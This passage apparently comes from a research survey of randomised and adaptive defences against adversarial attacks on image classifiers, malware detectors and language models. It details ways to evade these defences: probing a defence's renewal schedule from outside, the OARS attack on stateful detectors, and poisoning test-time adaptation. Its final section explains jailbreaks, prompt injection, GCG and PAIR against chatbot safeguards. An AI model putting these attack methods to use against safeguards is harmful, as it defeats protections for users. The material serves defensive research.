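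Liu and Wei found that the cleaning moves an altered image further from the original. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the original rose from 1.08 before cleaning to 3.64 after. Most of this movement came from the diffusion model's own noise, which affected the result about 170 times as much as small differences between the inputs did.

Liu and Wei found a real protective effect when they fixed the noise. Cleaning shrank the differences between images to about a quarter, so that images scattered about 1.00 from an original came out only 0.24 from their common centre. Diffusion models that compressed images more in this way kept more of their robustness once the noise was fixed.

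The rest of the measured robustness comes from randomness, and averaging does not remove all of it. A perturbation that has to work for many draws points in a different direction from the best perturbation for any one of them. An attacker who cannot learn the draws cannot use the best perturbation for each one, so the protection against that attacker is real, although Liu and Wei call it gradient masking, which suggests an illusion. The figure of about 46% is therefore a reasonable estimate for an attacker with a single try. The much lower figures apply to attackers who know the draws and, roughly, to those who try many times.

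*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how different cleaning methods alter ordinary images, and its results explain why these defences are easy to overestimate. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged, so an attacker can compute useful gradients as if they did nothing. Diffusion models change even ordinary images considerably, so the same shortcut gives misleading gradients. The attacker can instead compute the gradient through every denoising step, but this takes a lot of computation.

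*Keep It Real* (2025) gives an idea of how much computation this takes. Its attack on a weakened diffusion defence, with only nine denoising steps, ran for two days on two A100 data-centre processors, or about an hour and a half of processor time for each of the 64 images. All 64 were correctly classified before the attack. Afterwards, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images.

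Because these attacks take so much computation, researchers test new versions on small samples. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) and *NADD* (2026) both measure robust accuracy on 512 images. At around 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so small differences between separately tested defences could be due to chance. *NADD* averages 20 random draws per attack step. *Divide and Conquer* uses 200 attack steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet, which may be too few, since Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 against random transformations.

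Studies also still use different attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies that found AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences, and one that found projected gradient descent with averaging more effective. It uses AutoAttack anyway, with full gradients, so that its results can be compared with those for adversarial training.

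## How did moving-target malware detectors fare when attacked?

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested four defences as malware detectors. They had designed one of them, StratDef, themselves, while DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep were first designed for image classifiers. On Android, attackers who saw only the detectors' predictions got most of their adversarial examples past most of the defences. Three of the four defences hardly changed during the tests, which partly explains the result but also limits what it can show about the value of change.

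### How StratDef works

Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, have the defender start with a large set of candidate models from four families: decision trees, random forests (votes of many decision trees), support vector machines and neural networks. Some candidates have had adversarial training. The defender simulates attacks of various strengths and gives each candidate a score:

score = accuracy + F1 + AUC − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

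F1 and AUC are standard measures of how well a classifier separates two classes. The defender then keeps either the five highest-scoring models or the best model from each family, hoping that different families share fewer weaknesses.

The last step is to set the probability of using each model. One version of StratDef solves a Stackelberg game like MTDeep's, but accounts for how many adversarial examples each attack produces as well as how often they work. A simpler version ranks the models from worst to best and makes each model's probability proportional to its rank. With five models, the best gets 5/15, or 33%, and the worst gets 1/15, or 7%. StratDef then uses these probabilities to pick a model at random for each program it checks.

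In its designers' own tests, StratDef correctly classified up to 52.6% of inputs on an Android dataset and 100% on a Windows one when every input came from the strongest simulated attacker. But single models with heavy adversarial training also exceeded 50% and 90% respectively, so switching between models probably contributed little. The designers had also used the simulated attackers to tune StratDef, which may have inflated its results.

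StratDef was not tuned for a second test, which gives better evidence for combining different models. The attacker trained a substitute model on the target's answers and used it to produce adversarial examples. At most 19% of these fooled StratDef on Android, and fewer than 1% on Windows. An adversarially trained decision tree did reasonably well on Android, but more than 25% of the Windows examples fooled it.

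### The data and the attackers

For the 2023 evaluation, Rashid and Such used three datasets, each with equal numbers of harmless and malicious programs:

| Dataset | Platform | Programs of each kind | Features | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Android | 5,560 | 58,975 | Add or remove features |
| SLEIPNIR | Windows | 19,696 | 22,761 | Add features only |
| AndroZoo | Android | 15,778 | 10,000 | Add or remove features |

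Each feature is a one or a zero that records, for example, whether a program requests a certain permission or contains a certain network address. The attacker could add a permission to an Android program but not remove one, because the program might need it. Rashid and Such altered only these features and did not build or run the corresponding programs, so real attackers might find some of the changes harder to make.

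One attacker could only submit programs and see whether the detector labelled them harmless or malicious. The other also had the defender's training data. Neither knew the models or that the defence was a moving target. Rashid and Such note that earlier studies often assume attackers with similar knowledge. A defence that survived these tests might still fail against an attacker who knew how it worked.

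Both attackers tried transfer attacks and query attacks. In the new transfer attack, the attacker trained one substitute model from each of StratDef's four families and kept only the adversarial examples that fooled at least three of these models. In the query attack, the attacker copied features from harmless programs into a malicious one until the detector's answer changed, using up to 500 queries. The attacker with the training data began with the features most common in harmless programs.

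### How much malware got through

The evasion rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector calls harmless. The table gives the average rate, followed by the highest.

| Attack | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, without training data | 56%; 96.3% | 12.9%; 42.3% | 50.3%; 96.1% |
| Query, without training data | 72%; 99% | 69%; 91% | 90.3%; 100% |
| Query, with training data | 84.6%; 99% | 91%; 94% | 79.6%; 100% |

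The average evasion rates for transfer attacks include older attack strategies, while the highest rates come from the new one. On the Android datasets, the new strategy had an evasion rate above 65% against most defences, compared with about 50% for the older strategies. Transfer attacks did worse on the SLEIPNIR dataset, where the attacker could only add features.

Rashid and Such calculated the transfer rate by dividing the number of adversarial examples that fooled the target by the number that had fooled the substitutes. Keeping only examples that fool three substitutes raises this rate partly by discarding weak examples before they can count as failures. A rate of 96.3% therefore does not mean that 96.3% of the 229 malicious DREBIN programs in the test got past the target. It shows that an attacker can tell in advance which examples are likely to work, which is useful when each failure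 risks detection.

An attacker who trained substitute models on the detector's answers to only two programs achieved an evasion rate of about 40% on the Android datasets. Two answers provide almost no information about a particular pool, so many of these adversarial examples probably exploited weaknesses that most malware classifiers share. With more than 100 answers, the evasion rate exceeded 80% against most of the moving-target defences on AndroZoo.

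Query attacks were even more effective. Most defences failed within an average of 100 queries on the Android datasets and 150 on SLEIPNIR. On DREBIN, StratDef and a voting defence did much better than the rest, with evasion rates of about 20% when the attacker had no training data. The average over all seven defences was 72%, so the other five must have averaged about 93%.

Having the training data did not always help attackers. Rashid and Such report that it raised the evasion rate of query attacks by about 20%, but their average evasion rate for AndroZoo is lower with the data than without it. For transfer attacks, the data helped against weak defences but not consistently against strong ones. On SLEIPNIR, the transfer attack worked best when the substitute models used only a quarter of the data. Rashid and Such suggest that substitutes trained on the full data overfit, and that substitutes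 trained on a detector's outputs imitate that detector more closely.

Rashid and Such also looked for sets of changes that worked unaltered on several malicious programs. These would be easy for an attacker to reuse, but their average evasion rates were only 20% on DREBIN, 4.7% on SLEIPNIR and 3.3% on AndroZoo. The researchers took these sets from the results of an earlier attack rather than designing them for reuse, so an attacker who did design them could probably do better.

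### Using the same example again

A moving-target defence should at least stop an attacker from reusing an adversarial example that has worked once. To measure this, Rashid and Such submitted each example 100 times and counted how often it evaded detection, which they call the repeat evasion rate. In the transfer tests without training data, the average rate was 100% for DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep, the same as for defences that never change. For StratDef it was 95% on DREBIN, 53% on SLEIPNIR and 65.4% on AndroZoo.

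As with other random defences, how much a 53% evasion rate helps an attacker depends on whether they need one success or several. If scans are independent, a file sent twice gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.47², or 78%, but a file that must pass five scans passes all of them with probability 0.53⁵, or about 4%.

The 95% on DREBIN could mean that the adversarial examples fooled nearly all of StratDef's models, or that StratDef used one model nearly all the time. Ryan and colleagues point out that some versions of StratDef concentrate on one model. In one version for DREBIN, an adversarially trained decision tree handles 98.6% of inputs. Rashid and Such tested a different version, which takes the best model from each family. When tuned for a weak attacker who sends every input, it also favours that tree, using it about 90% of the time.

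In the query attacks, StratDef's repeat evasion rate was 100% on DREBIN and about 54% on the other two datasets.

### Why the defences hardly changed

| Defence | Models in the test | Intended change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | 20 altered copies of one network | Renew the models when idle | Answers stayed almost constant |
| Morphence | 4 copies, 3 adversarially trained | Renew the models every 1,000 queries | Answers stayed constant between renewals |
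| MTDeep | 5 neural networks | Draw a network for each input | The optimiser chose one network |
| StratDef | Models from several families | Draw a model for each input | Answers to the same input sometimes changed |

DeepMTD makes new models only when it is idle, which is a practical danger because a detector under constant attack may never be idle. Ryan and colleagues add that it is unclear how often the models were renewed in these experiments, if at all. The poor results therefore show how a fixed set of 20 copies performs, not how DeepMTD would perform if it renewed its models on schedule.

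MTDeep stopped switching between networks for a different reason. Its optimiser puts all the probability on one network if no mixture does better against the listed attacks. Forcing MTDeep to use its other networks could have made it easier to fool, although Rashid and Such treat this behaviour as a design flaw. The more basic problem was probably that its five neural networks shared too many weaknesses.

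Morphence's query budget was too large for pool renewals to interrupt most attacks. An attack that takes 100 queries and starts at a random point in a 1,000-query cycle has only about a 10% chance of running into a renewal. Submitting one adversarial example 100 times also usually fits within a single cycle. A repeat evasion rate of 100% is therefore weak evidence that old examples work on new pools, which Morphence's designers had tried to measure on images.

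Rashid and Such found that Morphence did slightly better than the other moving-target defences against query attacks, especially when the attacker could send only a few queries. Morphence used four models and did better than DeepMTD with 20, so having more models did not by itself make a defence more robust. Three of Morphence's four models had been adversarially trained, which may account for much of the difference.

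### Working out the schedule from outside

An attacker can find out whether a detector changes by sending it the same program many times. Rashid and Such tried this with 100 repetitions. DeepMTD, MTDeep and the voting defences nearly always gave constant answers, while StratDef's answers to the same program varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR.

To find Morphence's query budget, the number of queries it answers before renewing its pool, researchers sent it one program 10,000 times. The answer differed from the usual one between about 3,000 and 5,000 queries, and again between 7,000 and 8,000. Morphence's answer to a given program can change only when it renews its pool, and the last two changes were 1,000 queries apart, so the budget is at most 1,000. At the other renewals, the new pool happened to give the same answer as the old one. Repeating the test with a second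 program could confirm the estimate.

An attacker who knows the budget can try to complete an attack before the models change. This is easiest on a service with few other users, because if their queries count towards the same budget, the attacker may not know how much of it remains. The test is also conspicuous, since few legitimate users scan one file 10,000 times. An attacker may not need the test, because most of the attacks took far fewer than 1,000 queries.

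Rashid and Such recommend that defenders assume such settings will leak. They suggest drawing a different model for each answer, which would make a renewal harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. An attacker could still learn something about the schedule by comparing average answers over long stretches of queries.

### Fixed defences and false alarms

The evaluation included three defences that never change. One was a neural network with adversarial training. The other two, majority voting and veto voting, ran all of StratDef's models on every program. Majority voting used the most common classification, and veto voting classified a program as malicious if any model did.

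In the transfer tests without training data, most defences did no better than the single network, which was not the strongest fixed model available. In the StratDef paper, Rashid and Such had found that adversarially trained random forests and decision trees were the best all-round alternatives, but they used neither as a baseline here. Comparing StratDef with the best of its own models used alone would have shown more directly whether switching helped.

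The veto vote was among the hardest defences to evade. No transfer attack got past it on SLEIPNIR when the attacker lacked the training data, and Morphence let through only about 1%. A veto is hard to evade because an adversarial example must fool every model, whereas it gets past a random draw if it fools the one model picked. For any given example, a veto is therefore at least as hard to evade as a random draw from the same models.

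Veto voting also raises more false alarms than a single model would, because one mistaken model is enough to block a harmless program. If five models each wrongly flag 5% of harmless programs, and their errors are independent, the veto blocks 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of those programs. In preliminary tests for StratDef, Rashid and Such measured false-alarm rates of up to 25% for veto voting on DREBIN.

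A false-alarm rate of 25% would make a detector nearly useless, because most programs are harmless. In the full DREBIN collection, about 43 programs in every 1,000 are malicious. The detector would block about 239 of the other 957, so even if it caught all the malware, about 85% of its alarms would be false. This problem does not show up in the test data, which contain equal numbers of harmless and malicious programs.

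Rashid and Such measured false alarms while varying the share of adversarial examples from 10% to 90% of all inputs. Veto voting had a much higher false-alarm rate than most of the other defences throughout. Morphence's rate was also relatively high, which offsets some of the benefit of its robustness. StratDef balanced robustness and false alarms better, and it needs less computation than voting because it uses only one model per program. But if a detector's answers are random, honest users may find that it accepts a program one day and blocks it the next.

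### What the evaluators recommend

Rashid and Such still consider moving-target defences promising if designers make several changes. In the revised version of their paper, they first advise designers to check that a defence changes when in use. This check would have exposed the problems with DeepMTD and MTDeep early. But a detector that often switched to a weak model would also change its answers, so it would pass the check despite being easier to fool.

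They also recommend pools that combine different families of model, such as random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. StratDef's results support this, but many of its models had also received adversarial training, and the results do not separate its effect from that of diversity. Rashid and Such also describe Morphence's pool as diverse, although it consists of altered copies of a single base model.

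A third recommendation is that users should not control when a defence changes. Morphence's query budget lets an attacker influence the timing, so Rashid and Such prefer changes triggered by time or chance. The timing of these changes would be harder to manipulate, but they would still have to happen before an attack finishes. Ryan and colleagues suggest replacing models one at a time, so that a flood of queries is less likely to stop renewal altogether.

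Finally, Rashid and Such want detectors to notice attacks in progress. None of the four defences was designed to recognise a series of queries containing altered versions of the same malware. A separate monitor might recognise one, and the defence could then change its models or its probabilities. Monitoring is more practical for an online scanning service than for antivirus software on a home computer, because attackers can run their own copy of the software and test malware unobserved.

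### Newer designs

Ryan and colleagues object that the evaluation used the original version of each defence and left out much-improved successors. Sardino, the successor to DeepMTD, is much faster and does not have to wait for idle time to renew its models. But its designers tested it on road signs, so its speed does not show that it can detect altered malware.

*MTDroid* (2024), a later design for Android, is closer to what Rashid and Such recommend. As Ryan and colleagues describe it, MTDroid trains seven types of model, including decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks, on different parts of the data. It then makes several variants of each, using training data in which half the malware in a random batch has been altered to evade detection. It keeps the variants with the highest F1 scores, including at least one of each type, and takes their majority vote.

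In MTDroid's own tests, raising the number of variants per type from one to ten made MTDroid more robust but less accurate on unaltered programs. Ryan and colleagues question whether all the altered malware still worked as malware. If some of it didn't, the tests may have measured resistance to programs that no attacker could use. MTDroid's renewals also depend partly on queries, so users can still influence when they happen.

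## Do defences that react to their inputs work better?

A defence can react to its inputs by refusing queries that look like part of an attack, or by adjusting the model or the image before each answer. Attackers who adapted to these defences have beaten most of them. Adjusting the model also lets one user's inputs affect other users' answers.

### Remembering earlier queries

Most query attacks send an image classifier hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a defence that looks for this pattern. Like the memorisation defence, it stores past inputs, but it looks for near matches instead of exact repeats. For each account, it works as follows:

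1. Convert each new image into a list of 256 numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar pictures similar lists even if one is rotated or brighter.
2. Find the 50 most similar images that the account has already sent, and average their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, cancel the account and clear its record.

The threshold was low enough that only 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would trigger it if someone sent them in random order.

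An attacker who loses an account can open another, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner counted the accounts each attack used. Their attackers saw only the model's labels and tried to make it give a particular wrong one. NES, which estimates gradients, always succeeded but took 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts on average. The boundary attack, which starts from an image that already has the wanted label and moves it towards the original, took 14,720 queries and 288 accounts. In both attacks, the attacker lost an account about every 51 queries, which is the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier images.

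Attackers can also disguise their queries, for instance by changing the brightness of each image at random. The best disguise came from a neural network trained to alter images heavily without changing their labels. With this disguise, the NES attack succeeded 76% of the time and needed 97 accounts.

An attacker can still make about 50 queries from each account before the detector reacts, so the detector offers less protection as attacks come to need fewer queries. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, ran six undisguised attacks on the same detector, and all succeeded at least 98% of the time with at most 21 accounts. The Square attack needed only two accounts and 67 queries, including about 50 to find out what kind of detector was in use. To do this, the attacker sends one image repeatedly until the detector reacts, then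 sends it from a second account. If the second account triggers the same reaction immediately, the detector shares its memory across accounts.

### A memory shared by all accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses a memory shared across all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. It rounds an image's pixel values, computes hashes of many short stretches of pixels, and stores a small set of the hashes as a fingerprint. Similar images share many hashes. If a new fingerprint overlaps enough with any stored one, Blacklight rejects the query but leaves the account open. The hashes are hard to reverse, so an attacker can't easily calculate which changes would alter the fingerprint.

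In Li and colleagues' tests, Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries. It rejected over 90% of the queries in every attack except the boundary attack, and no persistent attacker succeeded. The researchers also simulated an attacker whose gradient estimates are all perfect and who therefore needs far fewer queries. In that simulation, Blacklight missed 19% of attacks modelled on projected gradient descent.

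Blacklight clears its memory every day or two to save space. According to Feng and colleagues, its designers calculated that an attacker who waited for the memory to clear after each rejection would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

### Using rejections as information

Feng and colleagues found a way to attack without waiting. Each rejection tells the attacker that two queries were too similar, so a series of rejections reveals how different queries have to be. Their method, OARS, modifies existing attacks. For NES, it has two stages:

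1. Send copies of the image with different amounts of random noise, and search for the smallest amount that keeps the share of rejected queries acceptably low.
2. Estimate the gradient with that amount of noise. If the detector rejects a query, draw new noise and try again.

OARS chooses the size of each step towards the adversarial example in the same way. The table shows results against Blacklight for 100 images per attack, with ε = 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 or a comparable limit on the overall size of the change. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries in successful attacks. Without OARS, all six attacks had a success rate of 0% on both datasets.

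| Attack | What the attacker sees | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99%; 1,540 | 100%; 10,551 |
| Square | Scores | 93%; 218 | 84%; 173 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 82%; 1,615 | 50%; 27,620 |
| QEBA | Labels | 98%; 1,294 | 50%; 37,924 |
| SurFree | Labels | 81%; 145 | 93%; 1,006 |
| Boundary | Labels | 98%; 3,302 | 38%; 4,262 |

Blacklight slowed the attackers down. NES takes about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 1,540 on one with Blacklight. But commercial services charge about $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

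OARS also beat a detector for industrial malware, raising HopSkipJump's success rate from 0% to 100% with an average of 985 queries. Combining Blacklight with a second image detector didn't help much, since the Square attack still succeeded 95% of the time on CIFAR-10.

A defender could hide the rejections by returning random labels. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker might still recognise random answers from their distribution. Worse, anyone who sent the same unaltered photograph twice might get a wrong label for it, which would be an adversarial example with no perturbation.

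### Honest users who send similar images

A stricter detector would force attackers to spread their queries further apart, but it would also reject more legitimate queries. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of legitimate images it rejected rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and each attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. On a service with a million legitimate queries a day, that change would raise the number rejected from 2,000 to 9,000.

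These false-alarm rates come from large collections of mostly unrelated photographs, but some honest users regularly send nearly identical images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. If a camera sent one still a second of an empty corridor, stateful detection could shut down the user's account in less than a minute. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of similarity measures. They note that designers usually set the balance between missed attacks and false alarms by trial and error.

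Newer detectors look for signs of an attack other than similarity between queries. The 2026 paper that reports evading Blacklight with a modified boundary attack describes a detector that flags accounts sending many images near a decision boundary, where the classifier's two most likely labels are almost equally probable. This should cause less trouble for the security camera, but the detector still judges each account separately, so an attacker could divide the queries among many accounts. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which presents a defence against adaptive attackers who see scores, cites a 2025 detector that analyses how each query differs from the ones before it.

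All these detectors need a series of queries, so they can't stop a transfer attack prepared on a private model. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore combined theirs with a form of adversarial training that uses examples made for other models. This cut the success rate of their strongest transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%. They acknowledge that their detector does nothing against the test set attack, whose queries are unrelated photographs.

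### Adjusting the model to each batch

Instead of refusing suspicious inputs, a defence can change the model in response to them. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, cite Goodfellow's case for changing models and argue that a defence should have the last move: the attacker commits to an image, and only then does the model adapt. Their method, dent, has no correct labels to learn from, so it makes the model more certain of its answers. It measures uncertainty by the entropy

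H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability the model gives to class c. With two classes, H is 0.67 for a 60:40 split and 0.33 for a 90:10 split. Dent processes images in batches of 128:

1. Classify the batch and compute the entropy of the answers.
2. Adjust the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through it, in the direction that lowers the entropy.
3. Repeat, for example 30 times, then answer with the adjusted model.
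4. Restore the original settings before the next batch.

A version called dent+ adjusts the settings separately for each image and needs only six repetitions. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, it raised one adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 82.3%. Another version, for networks without adversarial training, also blurs the images by an adjustable amount. Ten adjustments take about 26 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

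Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, tested dent+ on seven adversarially trained networks and found that almost all of its apparent improvement in robustness disappeared under better attacks. One network had a robust accuracy of 57.3% without dent+. With dent+, it seemed to reach 80.1% when AutoAttack targeted the whole defence, but the best attack reduced this to 58.4%. Under the best attacks, the effect of dent+ across the seven networks ranged from a loss of 0.6 percentage points to a gain of 2.4.

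A simple attack, projected gradient descent on the original, unadjusted network, worked about as well as any other, provided it aimed for confident mistakes. AutoAttack tends to stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where a small adjustment to the model can correct the answer. If the attacker pushes the image further, the wrong label is already the most probable one, and lowering the entropy tends to reinforce it. Adjusting the model after the attack therefore helps little when the defender doesn't know the right answer. An attacker who could also collect many images and choose their order broke dent completely.

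### Nine adaptive defences tested again

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine other defences that run an optimisation or similar repeated calculation for every input. Most clean the image before classifying it, and the rest adjust the network's parameters or internal values. The attacker knew the whole defence except its random draws. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, except in the second row, where ε = 2. The last column shows how many times longer each defence takes to give an answer than the base model alone.

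| What the defence does | Reported | Tested again | Base model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the network's internal values | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Alters the image to weaken wrong answers | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alters the image to strengthen the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
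| Cleans the image until altered copies get similar answers | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Cleans the image with a jointly trained attack detector | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Cleans the image with a separate attack detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Cleans the image by comparing it with others | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

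None of the five base models that were already robust became more robust with the adaptive defence, and four became slightly less so. Losses of one or two points could be due to chance, since Croce and colleagues generally tested 1,000 images, but a running time up to 407 times as long is hard to justify without a clear gain. The other four defences improved on weak base models, but even the best of them, at 33.7%, was less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

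The defence that strengthens the model's first answer can look useful without making the model harder to fool. Raising the model's confidence in the label it has already chosen does not normally change the label, but it distorts the confidence scores and makes attacks that rely on them less effective. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only labels, robust accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.

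Several of the original tests attacked the base model and then tried the resulting images on the full defence. AutoAttack's standard software returns the unaltered image whenever it fails to fool the base model, so many of the supposed adversarial examples were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead kept the most damaging perturbation they found, even if it had failed on the base model, and attacked the full defence directly where they could. They still consider adaptive defences promising, partly because a defence that takes more computation to run might take even more to attack.

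### How one user's inputs can change another's answers

Adapting to a batch creates a weakness that fixed models don't have. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, studied methods designed for a different problem, in which the images a model receives differ from its training data because of snow, fog or a noisy camera. Many of these methods recompute the normalisation from the current batch, replacing each internal value z with

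(z − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the batch's mean and standard deviation. Every image in the batch therefore affects how the network processes all the others.

Suppose a batch contains 190 clean images, whose values for some feature have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ten adversarial images with a value of 20. The adversarial images raise the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. A clean image with a value of 0.5 should stay at 0.5 after normalisation, but it becomes (0.5 − 1) / 4.5, or about −0.1, so the feature appears to be below average instead of above it.

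Wu and colleagues used gradients to design hostile images that would make the model give someone else's unaltered image a chosen wrong label. They tested six adaptation methods, including TENT, which dent builds on, using batches of 200 images with simulated snow, noise and similar damage.

| Dataset | Hostile images per batch | Success rate across the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 23–26% |
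| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 83–93% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 58–81% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 93–99% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 100% |

An attacker can also try to cause errors across the whole batch. Twenty hostile images raised the error rate of the simplest method, which only recomputes the normalisation, from 47.8% to 79.0% on the honest ImageNet images.

These hostile images could look like anything, but the attack also worked when they differed from ordinary images by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. With 32 such images in a batch, it succeeded nearly every time on ImageNet.

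The attacker in these tests knew the model's parameters and could read the honest images in the batch, as a dishonest employee might. An outside attacker would rarely know that much. Wu and colleagues suggest that an outsider could design the hostile images using similar pictures from the internet, but they did not test this.

The defender can limit the damage by giving 60% of the weight to the mean and variance from training, which the attacker cannot change, and 40% to those of the current batch. Combined with an adversarially trained model, this cut the attack's success rate with 20 hostile images from 100% to about 20%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The attacker could raise the rate again by adding hostile images.

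### Models that keep changing

Dent returns to its original settings after every batch, and Blacklight changes only its memory, so neither is the continually changing model that Goodfellow called for. Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), which Chen, Wu and colleagues also tested, comes closer. For each input, it finds the most similar images in a stored set of adversarial examples, retrains the network on them, and keeps the retrained network as the starting point for the next input.

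To attack such a defence, Chen, Wu and colleagues ran their own copy of it. They made perturbations that fooled the original model, let their copy adapt to them, then looked for perturbations that fooled both the original and the adapted model. They repeated this, adding one adapted model each time. With an adversarially trained starting model on CIFAR-10, RMC's robust accuracy was 77.9% under transferred AutoAttack examples but 39.6% under this attack, lower than the starting model's 44.3% without RMC. The attack worked even though RMC's parameters kept changing and the attacker knew neither its random draws nor its current state.

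Continual adaptation can still make an attacker's knowledge outdated. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that attackers will rarely have the current parameters of a model that continually updates itself, and that tests should count every input an attacker sends as part of the attacker's budget. This is similar to Goodfellow's "white fading to black box". But the paper studies attackers who submit inputs to steer the updates, and a 2026 attack on test-time adaptation, *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, also exploits the updates. Without correct labels, the model cannot reliably tell a useful update from a harmful one.

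The best result in Chen, Wu and colleagues' tests came from a defence that hardly reacts to the content of its inputs. After receiving a batch, the defender adversarially trains a new network from scratch with fresh random numbers and uses it to classify the batch. The attacker trained ten networks in the same way and looked for perturbations that fooled them, but many of these perturbations failed on the new network. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 45.3% for a single fixed network. On MNIST, it was 94.3%, compared with 86.6%.

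The gain seems to come from renewing the network, since the attacker must choose the perturbations before the new network exists. Part of the gain may be due to a weak attack, because the most effective version of the attack averaged the losses of the ten networks, a method that had missed many shared weaknesses in random mixtures. The defence is also far too slow for most uses, because every batch first requires a full round of adversarial training.

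## Does varying prompts or settings protect language models?

For a language model, the hostile input is text. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot break its own rules. A prompt injection consists of instructions that someone plants in a web page, e-mail or other document, hoping that a model working for someone else will obey them. Both are possible because a model reads its developer's instructions, called the system prompt, in the same stream of text as everything else.

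Someone attacking an image classifier has to stay within a perturbation limit, but someone writing a jailbreak can reword the whole request. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), counts an attack as successful if the answer fulfils the intent of the original harmful request, however different the new wording is.

Varying the prompt or the settings can make an attack text copied from elsewhere fail if the text depends on details that have changed. An attacker who writes a new text for the varied defence can look for wording that works across all the variations, much as attackers on image classifiers average over random transformations. Most tests of varied defences have used copied texts.

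### Random changes to copies of a prompt

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomised smoothing to text. Their main target was GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a string of odd-looking characters which makes a model comply when it follows a harmful request. These strings turned out to be fragile, and changing 10% of their characters at random could cut the success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes use of this as follows:

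1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy and judge whether each answer breaks the rules.
3. Take a majority vote, then return a random answer from the winning side.

If each copy gets a safe answer with probability α, and ties count as safe, the final answer is safe with probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 to N.

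In the tests on Llama 2, an open model, a typical attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. With q = 10%, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If the attack fails once eight characters of the string have changed, α is roughly 0.8 and a vote of ten copies is safe about 99% of the time. But if α is 0.4, the vote is safe 37% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy.

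SmoothLLM's guarantee is weaker than that of randomised smoothing for images, which covers every perturbation below a certain size. SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only if the attack stops working after a certain number of changes, and an attacker can look for one that keeps working.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, another open model, and 51% of the time on Llama 2. Replacing random characters in more than six copies of the prompt and voting among the results reduced both rates to below 1%. With two copies, the rates were about 14% and 3%.

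The results were less consistent for PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary prose. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Prose usually keeps its meaning when a few letters change, so a persuasive request can still work after SmoothLLM alters it. This is a serious limitation because 23 of the 34 attacks in Xu and colleagues' survey work only at the level of whole prompts.

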